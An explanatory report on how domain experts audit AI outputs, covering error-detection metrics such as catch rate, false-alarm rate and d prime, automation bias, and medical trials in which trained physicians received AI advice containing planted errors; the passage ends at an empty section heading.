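# Training domain experts to audit AI systems in medicine, law, biology and cybersecurity

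## What auditing an AI output involves and how to measure an auditor

Auditing an AI output means checking whether an AI system's answer, report or analysis is correct, complete and safe to act on. When the output is a diagnosis, a legal argument, advice on a biology experiment or a report of a software flaw, the check requires a domain expert, someone with professional training in the relevant field, such as a physician, lawyer, biologist or security researcher. Professionals who use AI at work make these checks every day, AI developers pay experts to make them, and laws adopted in 2026 require outside audits of the developers themselves. Finding out how well experts audit, and whether training improves them, requires a way to measure an auditor's performance.

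A small case shows what auditing an AI output involves. In 2024 Google published a research paper on Med-Gemini, a family of medical AI models that can write radiology reports, among other things. The paper included examples of findings that the AI had caught and radiologists had missed. One was an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" on a head CT scan. An infarct is tissue that died in a stroke, but there is no body part called the basilar ganglia. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help with movement, learning and emotion. The basilar artery supplies the brainstem, and doctors typically treat strokes in the two very differently. *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (The Verge, 2025) reports that the paper had more than 50 authors and that medical professionals reviewed it before publication. None of them caught the error, which Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed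 when he read the published paper.

Even this case requires judgement. Google called the phrase a misspelling and pointed out that the system had found a real abnormality. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought it much more likely that the model had made the term up. An auditor has to decide what the scan shows, what the sentence claims about it, and whether that claim could lead the next doctor to treat the wrong condition.

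### Rating, red teaming, output audits and company audits

People use "evaluating AI" for at least four jobs, and a person who is good at one may be poor at another.

A rater scores an output on a scale, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) had experts label AI answers about the news against written standards, then built automated judges to reproduce the experts' labels. Ratings are good for comparing models. But the Med-Gemini report could have earned a decent rating for finding the lesion and giving the side and the age, and still have been unfit to send to a colleague.

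Red teaming is testing a system by trying to bring out harmful or faulty behaviour. Judy Gichoya of Emory University did something close to it with MedGemma, a later Google model. The model gave the right diagnosis when she asked a detailed question about a rib X-ray, but reported a normal chest when she asked only what the same X-ray showed. That finding is valuable, but it doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use, because red teamers choose inputs they hope will make a system fail.

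In an output audit, the auditor takes the outputs as they come and judges each one, as Moore did. The auditor also checks for completeness, because an answer can mislead a sick person even when every figure in it is right. In January 2026, a Guardian investigation looked at AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. According to an account of the investigation in Android Authority, a technology news site, the summaries listed standard ranges for liver tests without mentioning that the numbers vary a lot between patients.

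A company audit is an outside examination of a developer's models, safety practices and compliance. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* divides this work into evaluations of the AI system, audits of how the developer trains it, audits of how and to whom the developer releases it, security audits, and governance audits of the institutions involved. Output audits supply evidence for part of this work. In the Med-Gemini case, a company auditor would ask how the phrase got past the reviewers, and why Google at first corrected its blog post without disclosing the change and left the paper uncorrected. In the AI Overviews case, Google removed the summaries for the specific phrases that the investigation had flagged and kept them for other health searches. Removing those summaries dealt with the audited outputs but left their cause unexplained.

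A neurologist can do Moore's job without knowing how language models are trained, but she would not know how to do a security audit. Most security auditors would not have noticed that "basilar ganglia" was an error.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Measuring an output auditor takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the auditor flags as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the auditor flags. Neither means much alone, since anyone can reach a catch rate of 100% by flagging everything.

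*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured a catch rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10% for people with teaching experience who checked an AI's scores of teaching videos. If an auditor with these rates checked 1,000 outputs, of which 50 were wrong, the auditor would catch 22 errors and miss 28. The auditor would also wrongly flag 95 of the 950 correct outputs, so only 22 of the 117 flags, or 19%, would point to a real error. Of the 883 outputs that passed, 28 would be wrong, which is 3.2%, compared with 5% before the audit.

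So a good deal of expert labour has reduced the risk in the approved outputs by somewhat over a third, and four out of five complaints are mistaken. The auditor looks even worse when measured by accuracy, with the right verdict on 877 of 1,000 outputs. Someone who approved all 1,000 without reading them would be right on 950.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) studies examinations in which candidates may use an AI assistant. It defines the "AI floor" as the success rate of the easiest strategy available to a candidate who lacks the skill, such as submitting the AI's own answer, and recommends that test makers estimate this floor before using a question. In an audit, the easiest strategy is to approve everything. When 95% of outputs are correct, an auditor who does this is right 95% of the time, so the floor for plain accuracy is 95%.

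An auditor's results change as models improve and errors become rarer. In the table, the auditor stays the same and only the number of wrong outputs out of 10,000 varies.

| Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Errors caught | Errors passed | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of passed outputs still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 880 | 1,120 | 800 | 52% | 13.5% |
| 500 | 220 | 280 | 950 | 19% | 3.2% |
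| 100 | 44 | 56 | 990 | 4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | about 4 | about 6 | 999 | 0.4% | 0.06% |

The last column falls steeply, mostly because the model improves. The auditor's contribution barely changes. In each row, the passed outputs contain errors at about two thirds of the original rate, or slightly less. But as errors become rarer, someone has to check more flags to find each real mistake: about five at 500 errors in 10,000, about 23 at 100 errors, and about 228 at 10. An organisation that pays people to follow up flags will be tempted to stop long before that, and an author who has received two hundred false complaints will probably not read the next one carefully.

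Rare errors also make an auditor's catch rate harder to measure. A catch rate of 44% measured on 50 errors has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, an evaluator needs about 50,000 outputs to get 50 errors, and has to know which outputs are wrong. This is the main reason evaluators use planted errors, which are known mistakes deliberately added to the material.

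### Telling skill from suspicion

If an auditor's catch rate rises from 44% to 73% during a training course while their false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 30%, the auditor has become more suspicious but no better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well an auditor can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, separately from how readily the auditor flags outputs. It comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty. In this model, every output arouses some doubt in the auditor, who flags it if the doubt exceeds a threshold. The amounts of doubt aroused by correct outputs form a bell curve, and those aroused by wrong outputs form a second curve of the same width, shifted towards more doubt. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making (2019)* gives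 the usual definition of d′ as the distance between the means of the two curves, in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the auditor can't tell errors from correct outputs.

The calculation needs only the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For 44% the position is −0.15 and for 10% it is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.13. For the graduate of the imaginary course, 73% and 30% give almost the same d′. The graduate would find 36 of the 50 errors in the first example, but would raise 285 false alarms instead of 95. An auditor who had really improved, to a d′ of 2, and still raised false alarms on 10% of correct outputs would catch about 76% of the errors, or 38 of the 50.

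More suspicion may still be worthwhile where a missed error can kill someone, since 14 more catches might justify 190 extra false alarms. But that is a change in the threshold for flagging errors, which a manager can make in an afternoon by instructing auditors. Teaching them to tell right from wrong takes longer, and a study that reports only catch rates can't show whether they have learned to do it.

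In the standard model, the auditor should flag an output when the evidence favours "wrong" over "correct" by more than a threshold factor. This threshold equals the odds that an output is correct, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a missed error. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the odds are 19 to 1. The auditor in the example flags an output once the evidence favours an error by about 2.2 to 1, which is the best policy if a missed error is about eight and a half times as harmful as a false alarm.

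If those costs stay the same and errors fall to 1%, the odds that an output is correct become 99 to 1, and the best threshold rises to nearly 12 to 1. An auditor of unchanged skill who adopts that threshold will catch about 5% of the errors and raise false alarms on 0.3% of correct outputs. A sharp fall in the catch rate can therefore be a competent auditor's rational response to a better model. An organisation that wants its auditors to keep catching rare errors has to tell them, in effect, that a miss is now far worse than it was.

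d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width, and a single pair of rates can't test that assumption. It also depends on both the auditor and the type of error. The same neurologist will have a high d′ for invented body parts and a lower one for a subtly wrong estimate of a lesion's age. As models improve, they will probably stop making crude mistakes first, which would leave errors that are rarer and harder to spot.

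### Automation bias

An auditor may pass a wrong output because they lack the knowledge to spot the error, or because they defer to the machine even though they know better. The second failure is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even against one's own correct judgement.

Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital group Providence, described to The Verge how a doctor could stop checking an AI's work. The doctor types a shorthand prescription for aspirin, "ASA 325 mg qd", and an AI turns it into plain English for the patient. After the AI has done this correctly many times, the doctor stops reading the patient's version. If the system one day mistakes "ASA" for an anaesthesia term, nobody catches the error. A refresher course in pharmacology wouldn't help, because the doctor already has the knowledge needed to spot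 it.

A low catch rate can result from either automation bias or ignorance, so an experimenter needs a comparison to show bias. The same people can judge a case before and after they see the AI's answer, or the experimenter can randomly assign people to see a right answer, a wrong answer or none. *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)* treats monitoring AI as a detection task and lists poor attention, low motivation and inadequate training as separate reasons a person might miss a warning sign.

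Frequent agreement with an AI isn't proof of bias. The signal detection model in *Beyond AI advice (2026)* distinguishes between how well a person can tell good advice from bad and how inclined they are to accept advice in general. An inclination to accept improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate. Ordinary users are well served by the habit of trusting a system that is usually right, but an auditor with the same habit defeats the purpose of the audit.

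The way a system presents its output may also shift the user's evidence threshold unnoticed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias (2026)* compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps the user examine hypotheses. Users of the second kind kept roughly the same threshold as they had without AI. Measures of overall performance can miss this difference. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight (2024)* finds that two possible countermeasures, training the people who oversee AI and showing them how confident the system is, have inconsistent benefits.

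### When expert judgement can be trusted

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, approached the question of whether experts' judgement can be trusted from opposite sides. Gary Klein had studied fireground commanders, who often saw at once what to do at a burning building and were right. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He still felt certain after statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing.

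They agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs that correlate with what the expert is trying to judge. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A commander's work meets both conditions, because buildings show signs before they collapse and the commander can see whether they do, while a stock picker's work meets neither. An expert's confidence can't replace checking these conditions, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one.

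In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. His review, as Kahneman and Klein report it, found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Physicians, nurses and financial auditors appeared on both lists. A financial auditor may be excellent with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at detecting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the norm.

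For a domain expert who audits AI, the field itself is often regular enough. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that important tasks in diagnosis and legal reasoning may satisfy the conditions, which seems fair at least for diagnosis. But the auditor must also learn how AI outputs go wrong, and the cues for that are poor. A struggling junior doctor hesitates or writes something clumsy, while an AI system can sound credible even when it is mistaken. Jonathan Chen, who directs AI education at Stanford's medical school, thinks this may be the greatest danger. The pattern of errors can also change with each new model, and even with the wording of the question, as happened with Gichoya's X-rays.

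Feedback is the larger gap. In the example of the auditor with 1,000 outputs, if a colleague follows up all 117 flags, the auditor will learn that 22 were right and 95 were needless. The auditor will normally hear nothing about the 28 missed errors, because nobody re-examines outputs that passed. This feedback encourages the auditor to flag fewer outputs, without ever showing what a missed error looked like. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where feedback leads people to learn the wrong thing. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He tested them by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected the patients and made his predictions come true.

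The shortage varies by field. A security researcher can often run the code and see within minutes whether a reported flaw exists, and a lawyer can look up a citation, but a physician may never find out what happened to the patient.

Some of this can be repaired. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. Researchers interviewed them about particular incidents, identified the cues they used, some of which were not in the medical literature, and built a teaching programme for new nurses that spread widely. Kahneman and Klein give no figures on whether its graduates caught more infections, but the method could in principle work for auditors who are unusually good at finding AI errors.

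Reputation is not enough to identify good auditors. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, include superior, reproducible performance in their definition of expertise, and note that some research relies instead on peer nominations, credentials or standing. Most people who hire experts to judge AI are tempted to do the same. Goldfarb and colleagues consider domain knowledge necessary but insufficient, so they also give candidates exercises, some with known scores and some ambiguous, meant to test how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is. This is sensible, but a careful reasoner may not have a high d′, which can only be measured by counting the candidate's catches and false alarms.

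### Confidence in adjacent fields

Expertise is often fractionated, meaning that a professional can be skilled at some tasks in a field but not others. A job title such as "physician" is therefore too broad a basis for assigning outputs to auditors. If an AI's answer concerns one disease, a physician may not know enough about that disease to audit it.

Suppose an AI tells a patient with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food. The advice is wrong, but it may sound sensible to a doctor from another specialty. Fat can be hard to digest when the pancreas or the supply of bile fails, and the BDA, Britain's professional body for dietitians, confirms that some patients need a reduced-fat diet. Pancreatic cancer, however, often leaves patients short of digestive enzymes, so they absorb food badly and lose weight. The remedy is to replace the enzymes with medication and keep eating. Dorothy House's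 *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026), a hospice leaflet, answers the question of whether to follow a low-fat diet with "NO". Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* (2025) tells patients who have lost weight to choose full-fat milk and butter, avoid low-fat products, and take more enzymes with fattier meals.

A doctor who approves an AI's answer outside their own field doesn't feel that they are guessing. Mars (2026) argues in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* that this happens because neighbouring fields share a vocabulary. The familiar words trigger the expert's usual pattern recognition, and because that runs smoothly, the expert never feels the doubt that would prompt a second look. Thinking harder may not help, since the expert still uses the concepts of their home field. Mars also claims that experts in this position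 do worse than novices, who know that the field is unfamiliar to them. The paper is theoretical and has no new data, so this stronger claim is best treated as a hypothesis. Kahneman and Klein support the more modest claim that professionals, and the people who observe them, have trouble seeing where the professionals' real skill ends.

Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. A structural engineer, for example, will refer a client to a chemical engineer. According to them, these occupations share standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. An expert hired by the hour to check AI answers, who never learns which verdicts were wrong, has little of the experience that taught the engineer the limits of their competence.

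## Medicine: trials in which trained doctors were given wrong AI advice

In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, published a policy holding doctors responsible for any harm that results from their use of AI. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026), the physician Sam Ashoo asks whether doctors can still check an AI's claims well enough to carry that responsibility.

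An obvious remedy is to teach doctors about AI before they rely on it. Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan ran two randomised trials with doctors who had already received this training. In one, the access trial, only some of the doctors could use a language model. In the other, the planted-error trial, every doctor could consult a language model's suggestions, but the researchers had put mistakes into some of the suggestions given to half of the doctors.

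### The access trial

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the access trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The researchers randomly split 60 licensed physicians with training in AI into two groups. One group could use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, along with conventional resources. The other group could not use a language model but could use any other resource, such as PubMed (an index of medical papers) or Google without its AI summaries, according to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*.

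Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients. Experts graded the doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

Fifty-eight doctors finished the trial. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case, so the gain didn't come from extra time.

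The university (LUMS) says the course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise when an AI is wrong. It concludes that training in how to evaluate AI output is essential, but the doctors in both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training is essential. The 27.5 points measure how much having GPT-4o helped doctors who had already been trained.

Comparing the Lahore trial with an American one does not show how much the course helped, because the trials differed in several other ways, any of which could explain the gap in results. In the American trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), half of the 50 physicians had access to GPT-4, and it gave them almost no benefit. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for those without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review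 of research on AI and diagnosis. The gain in Lahore was about 25 points larger. But the Lahore doctors scored only 43% without a language model, compared with 74% for the Americans, so the model had far more room to help them. The two trials also used different models and recruited doctors from different health systems.

In the access trial, GPT-4o alone also outscored the doctors who were using it, by 11.5 points (confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5). On average, these doctors would have scored higher if they had copied the model's answers. In the terms that Peh and colleagues use for examinations, they scored below the AI floor.

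The doctors did beat the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Qazi, the computer scientist who led the trial, said that these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. An auditor is useful in cases like these. Some of the 31% is probably luck, though, since a doctor who is worse than the model on average will still sometimes do better on a single case. And since the doctors did worse overall, they must have lost a lot in the other cases. They lacked a way to tell the cases where they would beat the model from the cases where they wouldn't.

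### The planted-error trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the planted-error trial, which took place between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations. For 22 doctors, all six recommendations were unmodified, while for the other 22, three of the six contained planted errors.

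According to the registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), the researchers meant the errors to be subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable autoimmune disease. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited as evidence an electromyogram (a test of the muscles' electrical activity) that was not in the case.

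Doctors given unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, and doctors given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, with a confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with the planted errors. After adjustment, that difference was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six vignettes, but the AI advice contained errors in only three. If the errors didn't affect the doctors' work on the other three, the loss on the faulty cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, those who consulted it lost roughly 40 points on the faulty cases. These rough estimates suggest that the headline figure understates the harm to doctors who read a wrong answer.

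Graders scored the doctors' own reasoning about the patient. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) sets out how the researchers planned to award points: one for each plausible diagnosis, up to two for the findings that support or oppose it, up to two for the top diagnosis, and up to two for each next step. Nobody asked the doctors to flag bad recommendations, so the score doesn't measure how many errors they noticed, or how often the doctors with sound advice wrongly rejected it.

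The trial also had no group that worked without AI. On the faulty cases, the doctors given planted errors lacked the correct suggestion their colleagues had and saw a misleading one instead, so the 14-point difference combines both effects. A doctor who ignored ChatGPT entirely would also have lacked the correct suggestion, and might have scored no better than the doctors who were shown errors.

An earlier American experiment did have an unaided baseline, though its participants were not graduates of the Lahore course. Bihorac reports that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to assess cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided accuracy. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help.

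### What an untrained group could have shown

Every participant in the planted-error trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that the course did not remove the harm but doesn't measure how much harm it prevented, if any.

The published results don't show whether the course made doctors less vulnerable to wrong advice, because the researchers didn't test untrained doctors. The trained doctors scored 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. Suppose untrained doctors had also scored 84.9% with sound advice. A drop to 61.7% with the planted errors would mean the course had halved the loss, a drop to 73.3% would mean it had made no difference, and a drop to 79.1% would mean it had doubled the loss.

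A course that teaches doctors to write prompts gives them practice at getting good answers from AI, which may make them more willing to accept bad ones. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* reports that general practitioners and internists rated AI as a more accurate assistant after a course than before it.

The missing comparison would need a larger trial. The Lahore researchers planned for 25 doctors in each of two groups, enough to detect a difference of 8 points. To detect that a course reduces the loss by 8 points, a trial would have to compare two differences across four groups. With the same spread of scores, that takes about four times as many doctors, or roughly 200. A medical school or an AI company could easily run a trial of that size.

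Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found one randomised trial, the planted-error trial, relevant to whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. He chose studies selectively and excluded preprints, so he could have missed another.

### Wrong advice from a person

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study medical diagnosis, object to calling the result automation bias. They think it may reflect the effect of inaccurate information in general. A doctor who receives a mistaken letter from a specialist will also make worse diagnoses, even though no automation is involved.

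Researchers can test whether doctors defer more to machines than to people by giving them the same wrong advice and varying only its supposed author. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) that attributed incorrect advice to an AI for some physicians and to a human expert for others. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted it at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. Similar adoption rates don't show that errors from the two sources do equal harm, but they make it look less likely that doctors are especially deferential to machines.

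The planted-error trial also didn't record what each doctor thought before opening ChatGPT, so its results can't distinguish automation bias from ignorance. Some doctors may not have known what was wrong with the woman with drooping eyelids. If they wrote down ALS, they were misinformed, but they hadn't abandoned a correct diagnosis.

The objection is largely right about the label. Patients get the wrong diagnosis either way, but the objection does affect what a course should teach. If doctors would have believed the same claim from a colleague, warning them about the particular failings of language models addresses only part of the problem. It is more useful to teach them to check any adviser's claims against the patient's record. In the myasthenia case, this would have exposed the missing electromyogram, even to a doctor who was unsure of the diagnosis.

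### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Unlike the Lahore researchers, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded what doctors thought before they saw the AI's answer. The participants were 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency.

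The physicians used CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and answers with citations. For this experiment it ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original choice.

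Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The average conceals two kinds of change, since physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report are enough to reconstruct what happened in each situation:

| CORA's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
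| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Chanda and colleagues focus on two rates, both of which would ideally be 100%. Adoption of correct advice is how often physicians who were wrong at first switched to CORA's answer when it was right. They did so in 110 of 171 decisions (64.3%). Resistance to wrong advice is how often physicians who were right at first kept their answer when CORA was wrong. They did so in 31 of 48 decisions (64.6%).

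In the last row of the table, where CORA and the physician were both wrong at first, the physician never ended up with the right answer. CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 decisions, and in 61 of them the physician's final answer was wrong too. The physician had given up a right answer in 17 of those 61 and had been wrong from the start in the other 44. Better judgement about when to trust AI might have prevented the 17 errors, but preventing most of the 44 would probably have taken more knowledge of dermatology. Sánchez writes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors in general about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results.

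The citations made a large difference to both rates.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own answer when no passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one. When a passage did seem to support it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. CORA's answer was wrong in all 23, so no passage could have established it.

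This is an association, because Chanda and colleagues did not control which citations looked convincing. The physicians rated the passages themselves after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already wavering may have read a vague passage generously, in which case the change of mind produced the rating. Hard questions could also produce both effects, by leaving physicians less sure of themselves and by having source texts that are easy to misread. The numbers are also small, and the confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. To test for causation, researchers would have to pair right and wrong answers with passages chosen to be conclusive, merely on topic, or contradictory, and include some answers with no citations.

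Physicians had good reason to trust CORA when a citation seemed to support its answer. Among the disagreements where this happened and one side was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144. The physicians reached the right answer in 101, fewer than if they had switched to CORA's answer every time. Simply telling them to be more sceptical would therefore have lost more correct answers than it gained. But switching every time would have caught none of CORA's 23 errors, so physicians need a better way to tell a good citation from a bad one.

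Telling doctors to check the sources isn't enough. Chanda and colleagues required their physicians to check every source, highlighted the relevant sentences, and reminded them each time to judge whether the source supported the answer separately from whether they agreed with it. The hard part seems to be distinguishing a passage that settles the question from one that is only about the right subject. One question required distinguishing two forms of rosacea, a skin disease that reddens the face. A passage describing rosacea is relevant to both answers, but it shows which is correct only if it mentions a feature that just one form has.

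Doctors could practise this distinction. A teacher could ask them to write down, before they open a source, what it would need to say to rule out their own answer. They could then compare pairs of passages on the same disease, one that proves the claim and one that only seems to. These exercises follow from the pattern of errors, but Chanda and colleagues did not test any teaching. They suggest changes to the software, such as a warning when the search has found only weak evidence, or a compulsory check before a physician revises an answer.

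### How much experience protects

Long practice in a specialty is also a form of training. In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

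| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the cases wrong. A hospital that looked only at average performance with a reliable AI could easily conclude that its senior radiologists added nothing.

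The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their ratings, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. Experience wasn't randomly assigned, and radiologists who stay in the job for decades may differ from those who leave.

A newer simulation with 20 residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar pattern. Residents with more radiology training had about one eleventh the odds of showing automation bias. The cases were written descriptions of breast images. An effect this large, estimated from so few people, may well shrink in a bigger study.

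Advice can also be wrong by omission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. An auditor who examines only what the AI has pointed out will miss such errors, so practice material should include outputs whose only fault is an omission.

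### Practice cases and AI-literacy courses

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried out a teaching exercise in which students track how their own thinking changes when they use AI. Second-year medical students heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then worked through a case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, ranked them again, and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

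Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the AI and 26 became less accurate. The weakest students improved most. The students who improved and those who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same rated it. They could tell that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made them more or less accurate.

The study compared students before and after they had access to the chatbot. Everyone heard the lecture, and Hayden and colleagues did not compare these students with others who had skipped the exercise, so the results don't show that it made anyone a better auditor. Missing feedback makes AI errors hard to learn from, and the exercise is appealing because it supplies some. The student commits to an answer, and a teacher can then show whether the AI helped or harmed. Hayden and colleagues recommend discussing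 the case with faculty afterwards. Sánchez proposes similar habits for doctors, suggesting that they list the possible diagnoses before consulting the AI, examine any disagreement explicitly, and regularly practise without it. He notes that nobody has evaluated how these habits affect diagnosis.

Most of the evidence for courses is weaker than it looks because of what the researchers compared. In the study of general practitioners and internists, participants scored higher on clinical scenarios when they used AI after the course than in the test before it. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the teaching from the AI's help. The participants had also volunteered and finished both tests, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, 139 students rated their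 own AI literacy at 3.57 before a course and 4.23 after it. This large rise in confidence may or may not reflect a rise in skill.

One randomised trial did have a control group without AI training. In *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, one group of doctors had five minutes of training in ChatGPT and then used it to answer questions about childhood asthma. The control group had five minutes of training in literature searches and then used ordinary internet searches. Because only the first group used ChatGPT, the trial cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of the tool. Both groups would have needed ChatGPT to measure the effect of the training alone.

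Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful for evaluating AI*, used a test better suited to measuring auditors. They asked final-year students to judge ten answers by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Five of the answers were wrong, so the test can give both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate. But they relied on the students to say which teaching had helped, and the students may not know. A simple improvement would be to give the same test to students randomly assigned to different courses.

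After studying whether training is enough, the Lahore group tested what could be added to it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. For every physician, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light showing how accurate the recommendation was likely to be. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

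Since both groups had training and faced the same errors, this is good evidence that the cues helped. It is less clear whether the physicians became better at judging the advice, because they could have benefited simply by following the traffic light. The light was based on the average rating from three other language models, so following it would fail if those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT and the light turned green.

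## Medicine: why physicians disagree when they grade the same AI answer

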